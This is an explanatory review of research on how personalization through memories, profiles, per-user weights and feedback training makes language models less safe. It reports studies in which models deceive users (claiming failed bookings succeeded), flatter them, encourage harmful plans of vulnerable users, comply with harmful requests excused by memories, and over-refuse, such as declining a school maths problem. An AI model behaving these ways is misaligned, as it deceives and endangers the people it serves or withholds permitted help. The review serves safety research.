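# Detecting safety regressions caused by personalizing language models to individual users

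## What personalization changes and what counts as a safety regression

A language model is a program that replies to text using patterns from the large body of text its developers trained it on. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on language models. With the simplest kind of chatbot, two people who type the same words get answers that differ only by chance. Personalization is any change in a model's behaviour that depends on stored information about the user or on training with that user's data or feedback.

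Developers usually test a model by sending it questions one at a time, without information about the person asking. Bogen, who heads the AI Governance Lab at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that personalization undermines such tests because the risk depends on both the model and the personal information it can use. If so, a model can pass its safety tests and still give some people worse answers than the testers saw.

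### One request, five kinds of personalization

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a meal plan to lose five kilos by June. Eight months ago, in an unrelated conversation, she mentioned that she had once been in treatment for anorexia. If the system stores nothing about her, the model receives only her request and the company's general instructions, and it writes an ordinary diet plan.

A system with a written profile puts a short description of her before the request. She may have filled in the profile herself, or a model may have written it from her chats. ChatGPT has done the latter since June 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it keeps a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, and updates it in the background. The profile will mention her anorexia only if the summarizing step kept it. A profile that says only that she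 is training for a marathon and likes strict plans would lead to a very different answer.

With retrieved memories, the system stores many separate notes, searches them when a request arrives, and gives the model the few that look most relevant. The search might return the note about her treatment or one about her liking for pasta. A third design skips the selection and gives the model as much of the text of her past conversations as fits in the context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in at once). If the old chat fits, her remark is included, but as one line among thousands.

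A system can also personalize a model with user-specific weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The system trains a small extra set of them on one user's data and loads it whenever she logs in. The model's input then contains only her request, so nobody can tell from it what the system has learned about her.

The last way to personalize a model is to train it on feedback. If a user has often given a thumbs-down to answers with health warnings, training on those ratings will make warnings rarer. The change may apply only to that user, or the developer may pool the ratings with other people's and update the model that everyone shares. If the ratings are pooled, deleting the user's data from the prompt does not restore the old behaviour.

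The survey *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for designs that personalize through the model's input. A process *f* turns information about the user, *S*, into a compact representation *U* = *f*(*S*), and a process *g* turns the interaction history, *H*, into a memory *M* = *g*(*H*). The answer to a request *x* is then *y* = LLM(*x*, *U*, *M*) rather than the unpersonalized LLM(*x*). User-specific weights and feedback training change the function LLM itself. The notation also helps locate faults, since *f* or *g* can drop or distort a fact before it reaches the model.

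Real products mix these designs. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Much of this material is not the user's own writing. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unilaterally. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 16% were not directly grounded in what the user had said. The sample is small, and the entries predate the prose profiles of June 2026.

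Leaving information out of memory can also make answers less safe. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI said it was steering the system away from storing health details unless the user asks. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but in the example above it would remove the one fact that could have made the answer safer.

### How many people this reaches

OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and opened it to free accounts that September. From April 2025, it could draw on all of a paying subscriber's past conversations. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reports that the June 2026 version started with paying subscribers in the United States and then spread to more countries and plans. It also gives OpenAI's figure of about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September 2026, which includes people who have turned memory off.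 Google opened a comparable feature, Personal Intelligence, to free Gemini users in the United States in March 2026. MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026) notes that it draws on Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube and is off by default.

Personal agents take actions as well as answer questions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, though not all of them may be active users. OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month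 plan on 2 December 2026.

People use chatbots for sensitive matters. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 20% use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support.

### User state, baseline and harm rate

User state means everything the system holds about one user that can change its answers, including memories, profile, past conversations, and user-specific weights. Users usually can't see all of it. OpenAI warns that its memory summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. An auditor who copies the visible summary into a test is therefore testing with only part of the user state.

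The unpersonalized baseline is the same model answering the same request with no user state. ChatGPT comes close to offering this baseline, since users can start a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized". But OpenAI may still use limited safety-relevant context there in rare, high-risk situations, which matter most in a safety test. Keeping the model the same can also be hard. Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes different Dots tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. If the personalized and baseline requests go to different models, the comparison measures the effect of routing as well as personalization. If an agent acts unprompted, there may be no request to repeat.

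In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 set questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to the same models without user state. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers without user state and 35% of answers from users' own accounts. Some of that gap may not come from memory, because chat products also add their own instructions to the model's input.

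A second experiment avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues gave the models simulated users' histories or profiles and ran a standard knowledge test of 514 questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with the simulated users than in any run without them. Both models in the study are now old, and the study measured variety and accuracy, not harm. It still shows that a model's score without personalization may not reflect what users receive.

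The baseline answer is not necessarily safe, and in the meal-plan example it may well be the harmful one. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which giving models the user's context raised safety scores by 43.2%. Personalization can reduce one harm and increase another, so anyone reporting a regression has to specify which harm increased. The judge (the classifier, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful) often needs information about the user, because a diet plan that is harmless for one person can be dangerous for another.

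The harm rate is the share of messages, conversations or users in which a defined harm occurs. The choice of unit can greatly change the rate. If 5% of conversations are harmful and a user has 30 conversations a month, their chance of at least one harmful conversation that month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, assuming each conversation independently has the same 5% chance of being harmful.

### Which comparison

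A safety regression is a rise in the rate of a defined harm under personalization, compared with the unpersonalized baseline or with the previous version. These two comparisons can give different results, and people often confuse both with a comparison between subgroups. A subgroup is a set of users who share a feature, such as age, a health condition, a pattern of use or the content of their memories. The figures below are invented.

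| Harmful conversations per 1,000 | Old version, no user state | Old version, personalized | New version, no user state | New version, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a past eating disorder | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For users with a past eating disorder, the new version reduces harmful conversations from 6 to 5 per 1,000, but the number added by personalization rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000. A team that compared only the new version with the old would correctly report progress, while a team that compared only the personalized model with the unpersonalized one would correctly report that the regression had grown.

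Comparing the subgroups in the new version gives 5 against 1, a gap of 4. A gap of 1 exists even without any user state, perhaps because people in this subgroup ask riskier questions, so only the other 3 come from personalization. A gap between groups shows who bears the most harm, but it does not count as a regression on its own because it does not show that anything got worse.

### Why the average barely moves

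Suppose that after a change 99% of users still have a harm rate of 0.1%, while for the remaining 1% the rate climbs from 0.1% to 5%. If everyone uses the system equally, the new average is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.099% + 0.05% = 0.149%.

If the share of conversations that are harmful rises fiftyfold for 1% of users, from 0.1% to 5%, the overall rate rises by only 0.049 percentage points. The overall increase equals the subgroup's share of use multiplied by the increase within it, so a small share dilutes even a large rise. In a million conversations, the number of harmful ones rises from 1,000 to 1,490. Among the affected users' 10,000 conversations, it rises from 10 to 500. For a product with 1.2 billion users, 1% is 12 million people.

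The average can even fall. If the same update lowers the rate for the other 99% from 0.1% to 0.04%, the average drops to about 0.09%, and anyone watching only the average will conclude that the update made the product safer.

### Sampling error, false alarms and power

Testers can't judge every conversation, so they judge a sample, and samples vary by chance, which is called sampling error. Suppose a team draws 10,000 conversations at random, one per user, from a system whose true harm rate is 0.1%. On average it will find 10 harmful ones, but about one time in twelve it will find 15 or more even though nothing has changed. The diluted regression above would produce about the same number, 14.9 on average.

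A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 15 harmful conversations in 10,000, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.08% to 0.25%. Over many repeated samples, at least 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Here the interval includes both the old rate of 0.1% and 0.149%, so the sample is compatible with no change and with a rise to 0.149%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and a judge who mislabels answers adds further error.

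The team sets a threshold for how many harmful conversations will raise an alarm. If the threshold is 16, a system with an unchanged rate of harmful conversations will reach it just under 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. Power is the probability that the test detects a real regression of a given size. For the diluted regression, power is about 42%, so the test misses it more often than not, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. A lower threshold would catch more regressions but also raise more false alarms.

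If the team instead samples 200 conversations from only the affected users, it would expect 0.2 harmful ones at the old rate and 10 at the new one. Raising an alarm at two or more gives a false alarm rate below 2% and power above 99.9%, and the team reads only a fiftieth as many conversations as before.

Safety regressions caused by personalization are hard to detect reliably in a real test. The harm is rare, so even a large sample contains few cases, and their number varies widely by chance. The harm also falls on few users, and the team running the test may not know which ones. The team could test a hundred subgroups, but at a 5% false alarm rate it should expect about five alarms from subgroups where nothing is wrong.

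The third difficulty is that the harms are not independent. A false or badly used memory stays in the user state across conversations, so a person who experiences a harm once is likely to experience it again. If the 500 harmful conversations came from 50 people, ten each, they would be much weaker evidence about users in general than 500 from 500 people. The calculations above assume one conversation per user, so they would give intervals that are too narrow if applied to repeated conversations from the same people. Statisticians correct this error with a factor called the design effect.

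## How stored memories and user profiles make answers less safe

In the meal-plan example, the answer was dangerous because the model lacked a fact about the user. Having facts about a user can also make answers less safe, even when every fact is true and harmless. These facts can make a harmful request look legitimate, make the model too quick to agree, or change how often it refuses. All these effects come from text the model reads before it answers, so researchers can measure them by sending the same request with and without that text.

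### Harmless memories that excuse harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) describes Audrey, an invented user who likes hiking. The model refuses one of her requests as dangerous when it has no information about her, but when it can read notes about her hikes, it treats the same request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, adding Audrey's memories raised the share of harmful answers from 1.4% to 5.8%.

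Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation. A model has to infer why someone is asking, and a memory can supply an innocent reason that the request itself does not contain. The memories that weaken a refusal come from a user's ordinary conversations, unlike in a jailbreak, where a user words a prompt to get around the model's safeguards, or in memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false memories.

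To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called PS-Bench. It has ten invented users, each with a long history of conversations about routines, hobbies, work and plans. It also has 750 harmful requests, most of them from existing safety tests, in eight categories such as self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. Five memory systems (LD-Agent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) each stored the histories in a different way and retrieved three memories for each request. Five language models then answered the requests with those memories, and again with the same instructions but no information about the user. A judge model labeled an answer harmful if it complied with the request and gave usable details. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 answers.

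The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over the eight categories. Results for the model with memories are also averaged over the ten users.

| Model | No memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) | 69% to 102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) | 16% to 28% |
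| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) | 69% to 112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) | 62% to 158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LD-Agent) | 138% to 244% |

Memory raised the harm rate in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memory. Much of this variation comes from differences in the models' harm rates without memory. The smallest rise was 3.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, and the largest was 21.9 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LD-Agent. Without memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a far lower harm rate than GPT-4o-mini, but its highest rate with memory was slightly higher (30.9% against 28.1%).

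The averages don't show how much the effect varies between kinds of harm. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate on self-harm requests rose from 1.0% to 39.8% with A-Mem. GPT-4o-mini's rate on requests about abuse was already 52% and fell slightly with four of the five memory systems.

The form and amount of memory also affect the harm rate. Mem0, which stores more abstract notes than the other systems, produced the smallest rise in four of the five models. Guo and colleagues also varied how many memories GPT-4o-mini received from LD-Agent. The model's harm rate was 25.1% with one memory, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. Adding a profile of the user's traits to the three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6%.

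To find out which memories make answers less safe, the researchers added harmless conversations about irritability, depression, illness, money trouble or loneliness to some users' histories. Compared with no memory, harm rates rose mainly in the categories closest to the added theme, and stayed about the same or fell in others. Guo and colleagues conclude that harm depends on the match between memory and request, rather than the amount of memory. But their figures for one, three and ten memories suggest that the amount matters too, perhaps because a longer list is more likely to contain a match.

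For a harder test, a language model wrote 1,986 harmful requests to fit the lives of the ten users. One, written for a user called Caroline, was for instructions on rewiring a pottery kiln to melt identifying marks off metal. GPT-4o-mini refused without memory, but with notes from A-Mem it called the request "a pretty intense project" and began to explain. The paper summarizes those notes as being about hiking, biking and camping, so a memory doesn't always need to match the request closely to weaken a refusal.

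On these harder requests, memory raised Qwen3-235B's average harm rate from 11.4% to 25.4% across three memory systems. The rate was highest, at 37.1%, for Deborah, who has lost close relatives and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support. It was lowest, at 13.9%, for Evan, who mostly chats about his daily routine. Guo and colleagues infer that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. Deborah is only one user, her requests differ from Evan's, and the model gave harmful answers to more of hers even without memory (15.8% against 6.6%). A third user, Jon, had the largest relative rise, from 4.9% to 17.7%.

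Guo and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal representations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes from text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests and found a direction that separated the two groups. The benchmark's harmful requests lay near the harmful group without memory, but moved towards the harmless group when memories from A-Mem were added. This fits the idea that memory makes the model interpret a request as more innocent. But the result comes from one small model, and the added text might shift the numbers without causing the harmful answers.

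A reminder can make answers safer without removing memories from the input. A model first picks out memories that might excuse the user's request, then writes a short warning against using personal information to justify an unsafe answer. When Guo and colleagues tested this method on GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems, the harm rate fell by 27.4% on average. It fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS and from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU.

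They take this as evidence that intent legitimation is the main cause of the problem. However, both of those rates are below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini scored with no memory. A reminder that only cancelled the effect of memory would have brought the rate back to 23.1%, so this one probably also made the model more cautious in general. With the reminder, the model answered questions about past conversations roughly as well as before when it used MemOS or MemU, but with A-Mem its score on those questions fell from 30.0 to 24.4 or 21.2 (the paper gives both figures).

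### Memory and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It becomes a safety problem when the user is wrong about something important, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. A stored profile gives the model more clues about what the user wants to hear.

Four studies measured whether user information makes models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the chat histories of real people. The other three relied largely or wholly on invented ones: *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

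| Study | Users | What the model read about them | Models | Measure of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 38 US students | Two weeks of chats, or a profile drawn from them | 5 | Share of replies that find no fault with someone in the wrong |
| Kelley and Riedl | 500 invented personas | A short description of traits | 9 | A judge's choice between answers with and without the persona |
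| Pulipaka and colleagues | 200 invented cases | A list of 4 to 16 memories | 18 | Share of cases where at least one of three answers defers to the user |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Invented profiles and profiles from Reddit posts | A profile, retrieved conversations, or both | 13 | A judge's score for resisting the user's preferences |

Jain and colleagues took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions that any student might ask and measured the share of replies that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. When the models had no information about the user, that share ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

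A profile drawn from the student's chats added 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The chats themselves added only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. For Llama 4 Scout, the chats added 25 points and the profile made no significant difference. Neither made a significant difference for GPT-5.1.

The profile summary had more effect than the full conversations, but it also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain adds that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Testers who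 compare a long history only with an empty one can't tell whether the personal information or the extra text caused the change.

Political mirroring, by contrast, increased only if the model had guessed the students' political views accurately. The students measured this by rating how well explanations of policy, written with and without access to their chats, matched their own views.

Kelley and Riedl found that the effect of personalization depends on whether the model acts as an adviser or as a peer. When users asked for personal advice, the models comforted them more with a persona and also challenged them more. Their judge compared an answer written with a persona to one written without, so 50% means no difference. It chose the personalized answer as more emotionally validating 66% of the time, but as more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time.

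In debates, where the model defended an opinion against a peer, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position 70% of the time. To test whether a model would also give in, the researchers had Qwen3-235B defend its position for ten rounds. It did not give in significantly more often when it knew the other side's persona, but it gave in more often when the other side argued from invented personal experience. The latter result concerns what users write in the conversation as much as what the system has stored about them.

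Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the forum that Jain and colleagues used, but got different results. They found that a persona had no consistent effect on how much blame the model gave the user. Their personas had random traits and came with no instruction to use them, while Jain and colleagues used profiles of real people and told the model to personalize. The two teams also tested mostly different models. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy could therefore start with the instruction to personalize, which is easy to change.

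The most alarming figure comes from PersistBench. The median model failed 97.8% of its sycophancy cases, and even the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. Pulipaka and colleagues say that these cases approximate the risk in real use, but the way they built the benchmark makes that doubtful. They used a search procedure that favoured the combinations of memories and questions most likely to make models fail. They also counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. If the three answers fail independently, a failure rate of 72% per answer is enough to produce the median figure:

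1 − (1 − 0.72)³ = 1 − 0.28³ ≈ 97.8%.

Failures dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so memory contributes to the problem even if the benchmark exaggerates its frequency. PersistBench also shows that the problem is hard to fix by withholding memories. When the system passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%. But the model then failed to use memories in 97% of the cases that required them, up from 20%. Having a second model choose the memories barely changed sycophancy.

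Wang, Wu and colleagues tested profiles and retrieved memories separately and together, using a judge to score how well each model resisted drifting towards the user's preferences. Personalization lowered the scores by 61.7% on average, which does not mean that 61.7% of answers were sycophantic. Most of the drop came from the profile. On the judge's five-point scale, a profile alone lowered the score by 2.08 points, memories alone by 0.56, and the two together by about 2.31.

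The same study has good evidence that the content of a profile affects the answers. Reversing the preference stated in a profile switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side. Personalized answers to requests for advice also left out more of the useful options. The chance of an omission varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, so different groups may miss different advice without knowing it.

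Wang, Wu and colleagues also asked the models to consider first whether they needed the personal information. This worked well against irrelevant personal remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. It helped much less with sycophancy, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 without personalization. It may be harder for a model to ignore what it has read about someone's opinions than to leave out a remark about their job.

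Profiles had a larger effect than conversations or retrieved memories in Wang, Wu and colleagues' study and in three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested. ChatGPT's switch to prose profiles in June 2026 is therefore worth checking, although neither study tested ChatGPT's own memory.

### How a stated identity changes refusals

A profile can affect refusals even if it contains only one fact. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told models the user's identity in one short sentence. They tested 31 identities covering age, religion, race, gender, sexuality, disability and politics, and measured how often each model refused harmful requests.

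With GPT-3.5, stating any identity made the model refuse more often, by an amount that depended on the identity. Whether an identity raised or lowered refusals varied between models, but saying that the user was a minor typically led to more refusals, and saying that the user was non-binary tended to lead to fewer. Combined identities, such as a middle-aged Hindu man, sometimes gave results quite different from those for each identity alone. Testing one attribute at a time could therefore miss problems that appear only when attributes are combined.

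More refusals do not always make a model better. In one example, a model that knew its user was Muslim refused to solve a school maths problem about the profit on a renovated house, on the grounds that it promoted fraud. For this reason, Vijjini and colleagues also tested the models on general knowledge, maths and programming. They combined safety and usefulness in one measure of personalization bias:

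PB = √( average over identities of ‖f(u) − μ‖² ).

Here f(u) is the pair of safety and usefulness scores for identity u, and μ is the average pair over all identities. If every identity gets the same scores, PB is zero. The open models tested scored between 1.63 and 4.76. PB measures how much a model's treatment of users varies, and some of that variation may be desirable. For example, a model that answers a request for sexual content the same way for a minor as for an adult would have a lower PB but be less safe.

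Telling Llama 3.1 8B that safety and reasoning should not depend on the user's identity cut its PB from 3.53 to 1.84, but instructions of this kind often made the model less useful overall.

The GPT-3.5 result seems to conflict with PS-Bench, where information about the user led to fewer refusals. One possible explanation is that a memory about a hobby or job can give the model a reason to think a harmful request is innocent, while an identity alone does not. The studies also used different models and memory designs, and neither tested this explanation.

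### When information about the user makes answers safer

Other studies find that knowing the user helps. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents 92,908 generated scenarios in which students aged 7 to 22 ask a chatbot for help. Each includes a student profile with details such as age, personality, mood and stage of learning. Judge models rated the answers from 1 to 5 for noticing risks, recognizing the student's emotional state and suiting the student's profile. When given only the question, all 18 models averaged below 2.5.

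Jia and colleagues report that models give safer and more empathetic answers when they can see the user's profile as well as the question. Part of this improvement is almost guaranteed, because a third of the score is for suiting the profile, and a model that hasn't seen it can only do that by luck. But the difficulty is also real, since a kind, seemingly harmless reply may calm one student and push another towards dropping out, and the model can't tell them apart from the question alone. The evaluation that Luo and colleagues cite, in which the user's context raised safety scores by 43.2%, also scored how well answers suited the user's vulnerabilities.

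These results are compatible with those from PS-Bench because the two tests use different kinds of request. PS-Bench uses requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks. Without memory, the models already refuse most of them, so information about the user can do little to increase refusals and may give the models a reason to comply. In CASTLE, the best answer depends on the student, so a model without the profile has to guess.

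The same user state can make some answers safer and others less safe. In the meal-plan example, a note about the woman's anorexia could stop the model from writing a strict diet. If another note says she works in a pharmacy, the model might be more willing to tell her which medicines are dangerous in overdose.

A warmer answer could also count as an improvement in one test and a regression in another. CASTLE rewards empathy, but Kelley and Riedl found that personas make models more emotionally validating, which they treat as a possible sign of sycophancy.

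The two kinds of test overlap most on self-harm, because knowing that someone is vulnerable should make a model more careful. In PS-Bench, memory raised the rate of harmful answers to self-harm requests in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. Most of those memories were about everyday life, so they gave the model little sign that the user was vulnerable. Still, a developer can't assume that a model with more information about a person will use it to protect them.

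### Invented users, older models

Of the studies discussed here, only Jain and colleagues used real people's chat histories. The histories came from 38 students, but the test questions were not ones the students had asked. The other studies used invented users, except that Wang, Wu and colleagues reconstructed some of theirs from Reddit posts.

Differences between these tests and real use could bias the results in either direction. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave every user a complete profile with ten attributes, including physical and mental health. Real profiles are often less complete, so their effect may be smaller. PS-Bench tests a single message with three memories, while the information stored about a real user can grow for years. Guo and colleagues point out that a harmful answer may enter the memory and make the next refusal less likely. They did not test this, but if it happens, harm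 would build up in the same users over time, and single-message tests would underestimate it.

The requests are artificial as well. Every request in PS-Bench's main test is there because it is harmful, and in real use such requests are a small share of messages. Suppose the share is one in 1,000. GPT-4o's harm rate on these requests rose from 14.5% to 29.3% with MemU. The increase over all messages would be

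0.001 × (0.293 − 0.145) ≈ 0.00015,

or about 15 more harmful answers per 100,000 messages. None of these studies measured how often real users send such requests, so none of them can say how much harm a product causes.

The studies also tested older models. PS-Bench covers models from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2, and Vijjini and colleagues tested models as old as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The newest models in any of the studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have successors. It isn't clear that newer models are less affected. GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' study, and GPT-5.2 had the fewest sycophancy failures in PersistBench. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a user profile, its score for resisting sycophancy fell from 76.2 to 10.3. The tests differ too much to show whether GPT-5.4 is worse than its predecessors or was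 given a harder test.

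## How training on one user's data or feedback makes a model less safe

Deleting a user's memories and profile stops the effects described so far, but it does not undo the effects of training on that user's data or feedback, because training changes the model's weights.

Luo and colleagues write a personalized model's weights as θᵤ = θ + Δθᵤ, where θ is the weights that all users share and Δθᵤ is the change learned from user *u*. Δθᵤ is usually a small extra set of weights called an adapter, most commonly of the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) type. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a two-stage design. The developer first trains an adapter on many users' data and merges it into the shared model. A second adapter then learns from one person's history, with each past record as a training example. The second stage needs only data already on the phone.

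### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Near the end of a model's training, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Companies that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) don't repeat this expensive step. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that these companies implicitly assume the model will still refuse such requests after fine-tuning.

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the user means no harm. Several groups have since found the same effect, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Many people have had 100 conversations with a chatbot. Content filters can't prevent the damage,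 because the examples contain nothing harmful to filter out.

How much safety a model loses depends on the data's format as well as its topic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which a Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on school maths problems. It also cites evidence that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduce safety the most. If that holds for personal data, someone who mostly asks for recipes and workout plans could end up with a less safe model than someone who chats in plain paragraphs.

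*SaLoRA* (2025) traces the loss of safety to changes in how a model internally represents harmful prompts and the safe answers to them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that during fine-tuning, the representations behind refusals drift in direction, their geometric structure becomes distorted, and updates for the new task increasingly interfere with them. Personal data may make this worse because one user supplies little of it. Luo and colleagues warn that a model trained on scarce data can fit it too closely and forget more general behaviour, including its safeguards, though they base this on other work and did not measure it.

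A model can also become less safe again after a developer has repaired it. *SafeGene* (2026) considers customized models that developers repeatedly update with new interaction data, where each update puts safety at risk again.

### What researchers have measured for individual users

Most of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned for a task, not for a person. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied personalization more directly, using reward models, which score answers and which developers use to train chatbots. They started with a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, and trained a separate copy on each user's preferences. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

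The drop in safety scores appeared in only two of the three datasets, both with simulated users. In the third, which contained five real people's ratings of summaries, the scores hardly changed. Those five mostly agreed with one another, so the models had little individual taste to learn, whereas users in one of the simulated datasets had opposite preferences by design. The results therefore don't show what would happen with real people whose tastes differ widely.

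Users also don't interact with a reward model directly. If it has lost some of its preference for safe answers, a chatbot trained with it would probably become less safe too, but Dong and colleagues did not train one. They also found a benefit that a developer would have to weigh against the loss of safety. For one simulated user, who disagreed with the majority most of the time, only the individual reward models worked well.

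### Training on approval

Feedback training works differently, because users' reactions decide which answers the model learns to give.

Users rarely like refusals, so training a model on their feedback can make it less safe. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. They first built a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, and found that it sometimes penalized valid refusals. Filtering its training data with a safety classifier barely helped. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same helpfulness and safety rewards, but gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the two versions rewarded for predicted hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version that wasn't, but both scored lower on safety and helpfulness in offline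 tests. The training also sometimes produced a model that ended its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

Han and colleagues reported average safety scores, which can't show whether the loss fell on particular users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that question with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

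1. The model answered users in situations that another language model had written.
2. A language model playing the user rated each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training made the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The table shows the four environments they used.

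| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To say that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user asks whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
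| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well in most of these situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme.

### Harming one user in fifty

In that first experiment, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who approved of answers that encouraged their harmful plans, and others, who approved of good advice. The model also read background notes about each user, much like a chatbot's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

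Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them. It encouraged their harmful plans but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

In a related run with 10% gameable users, the researchers tested the model on two versions of an invented user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The versions differed only in the character traits given in the notes about him. The model told him to take a small dose when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but challenged his belief that he needed the drug when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

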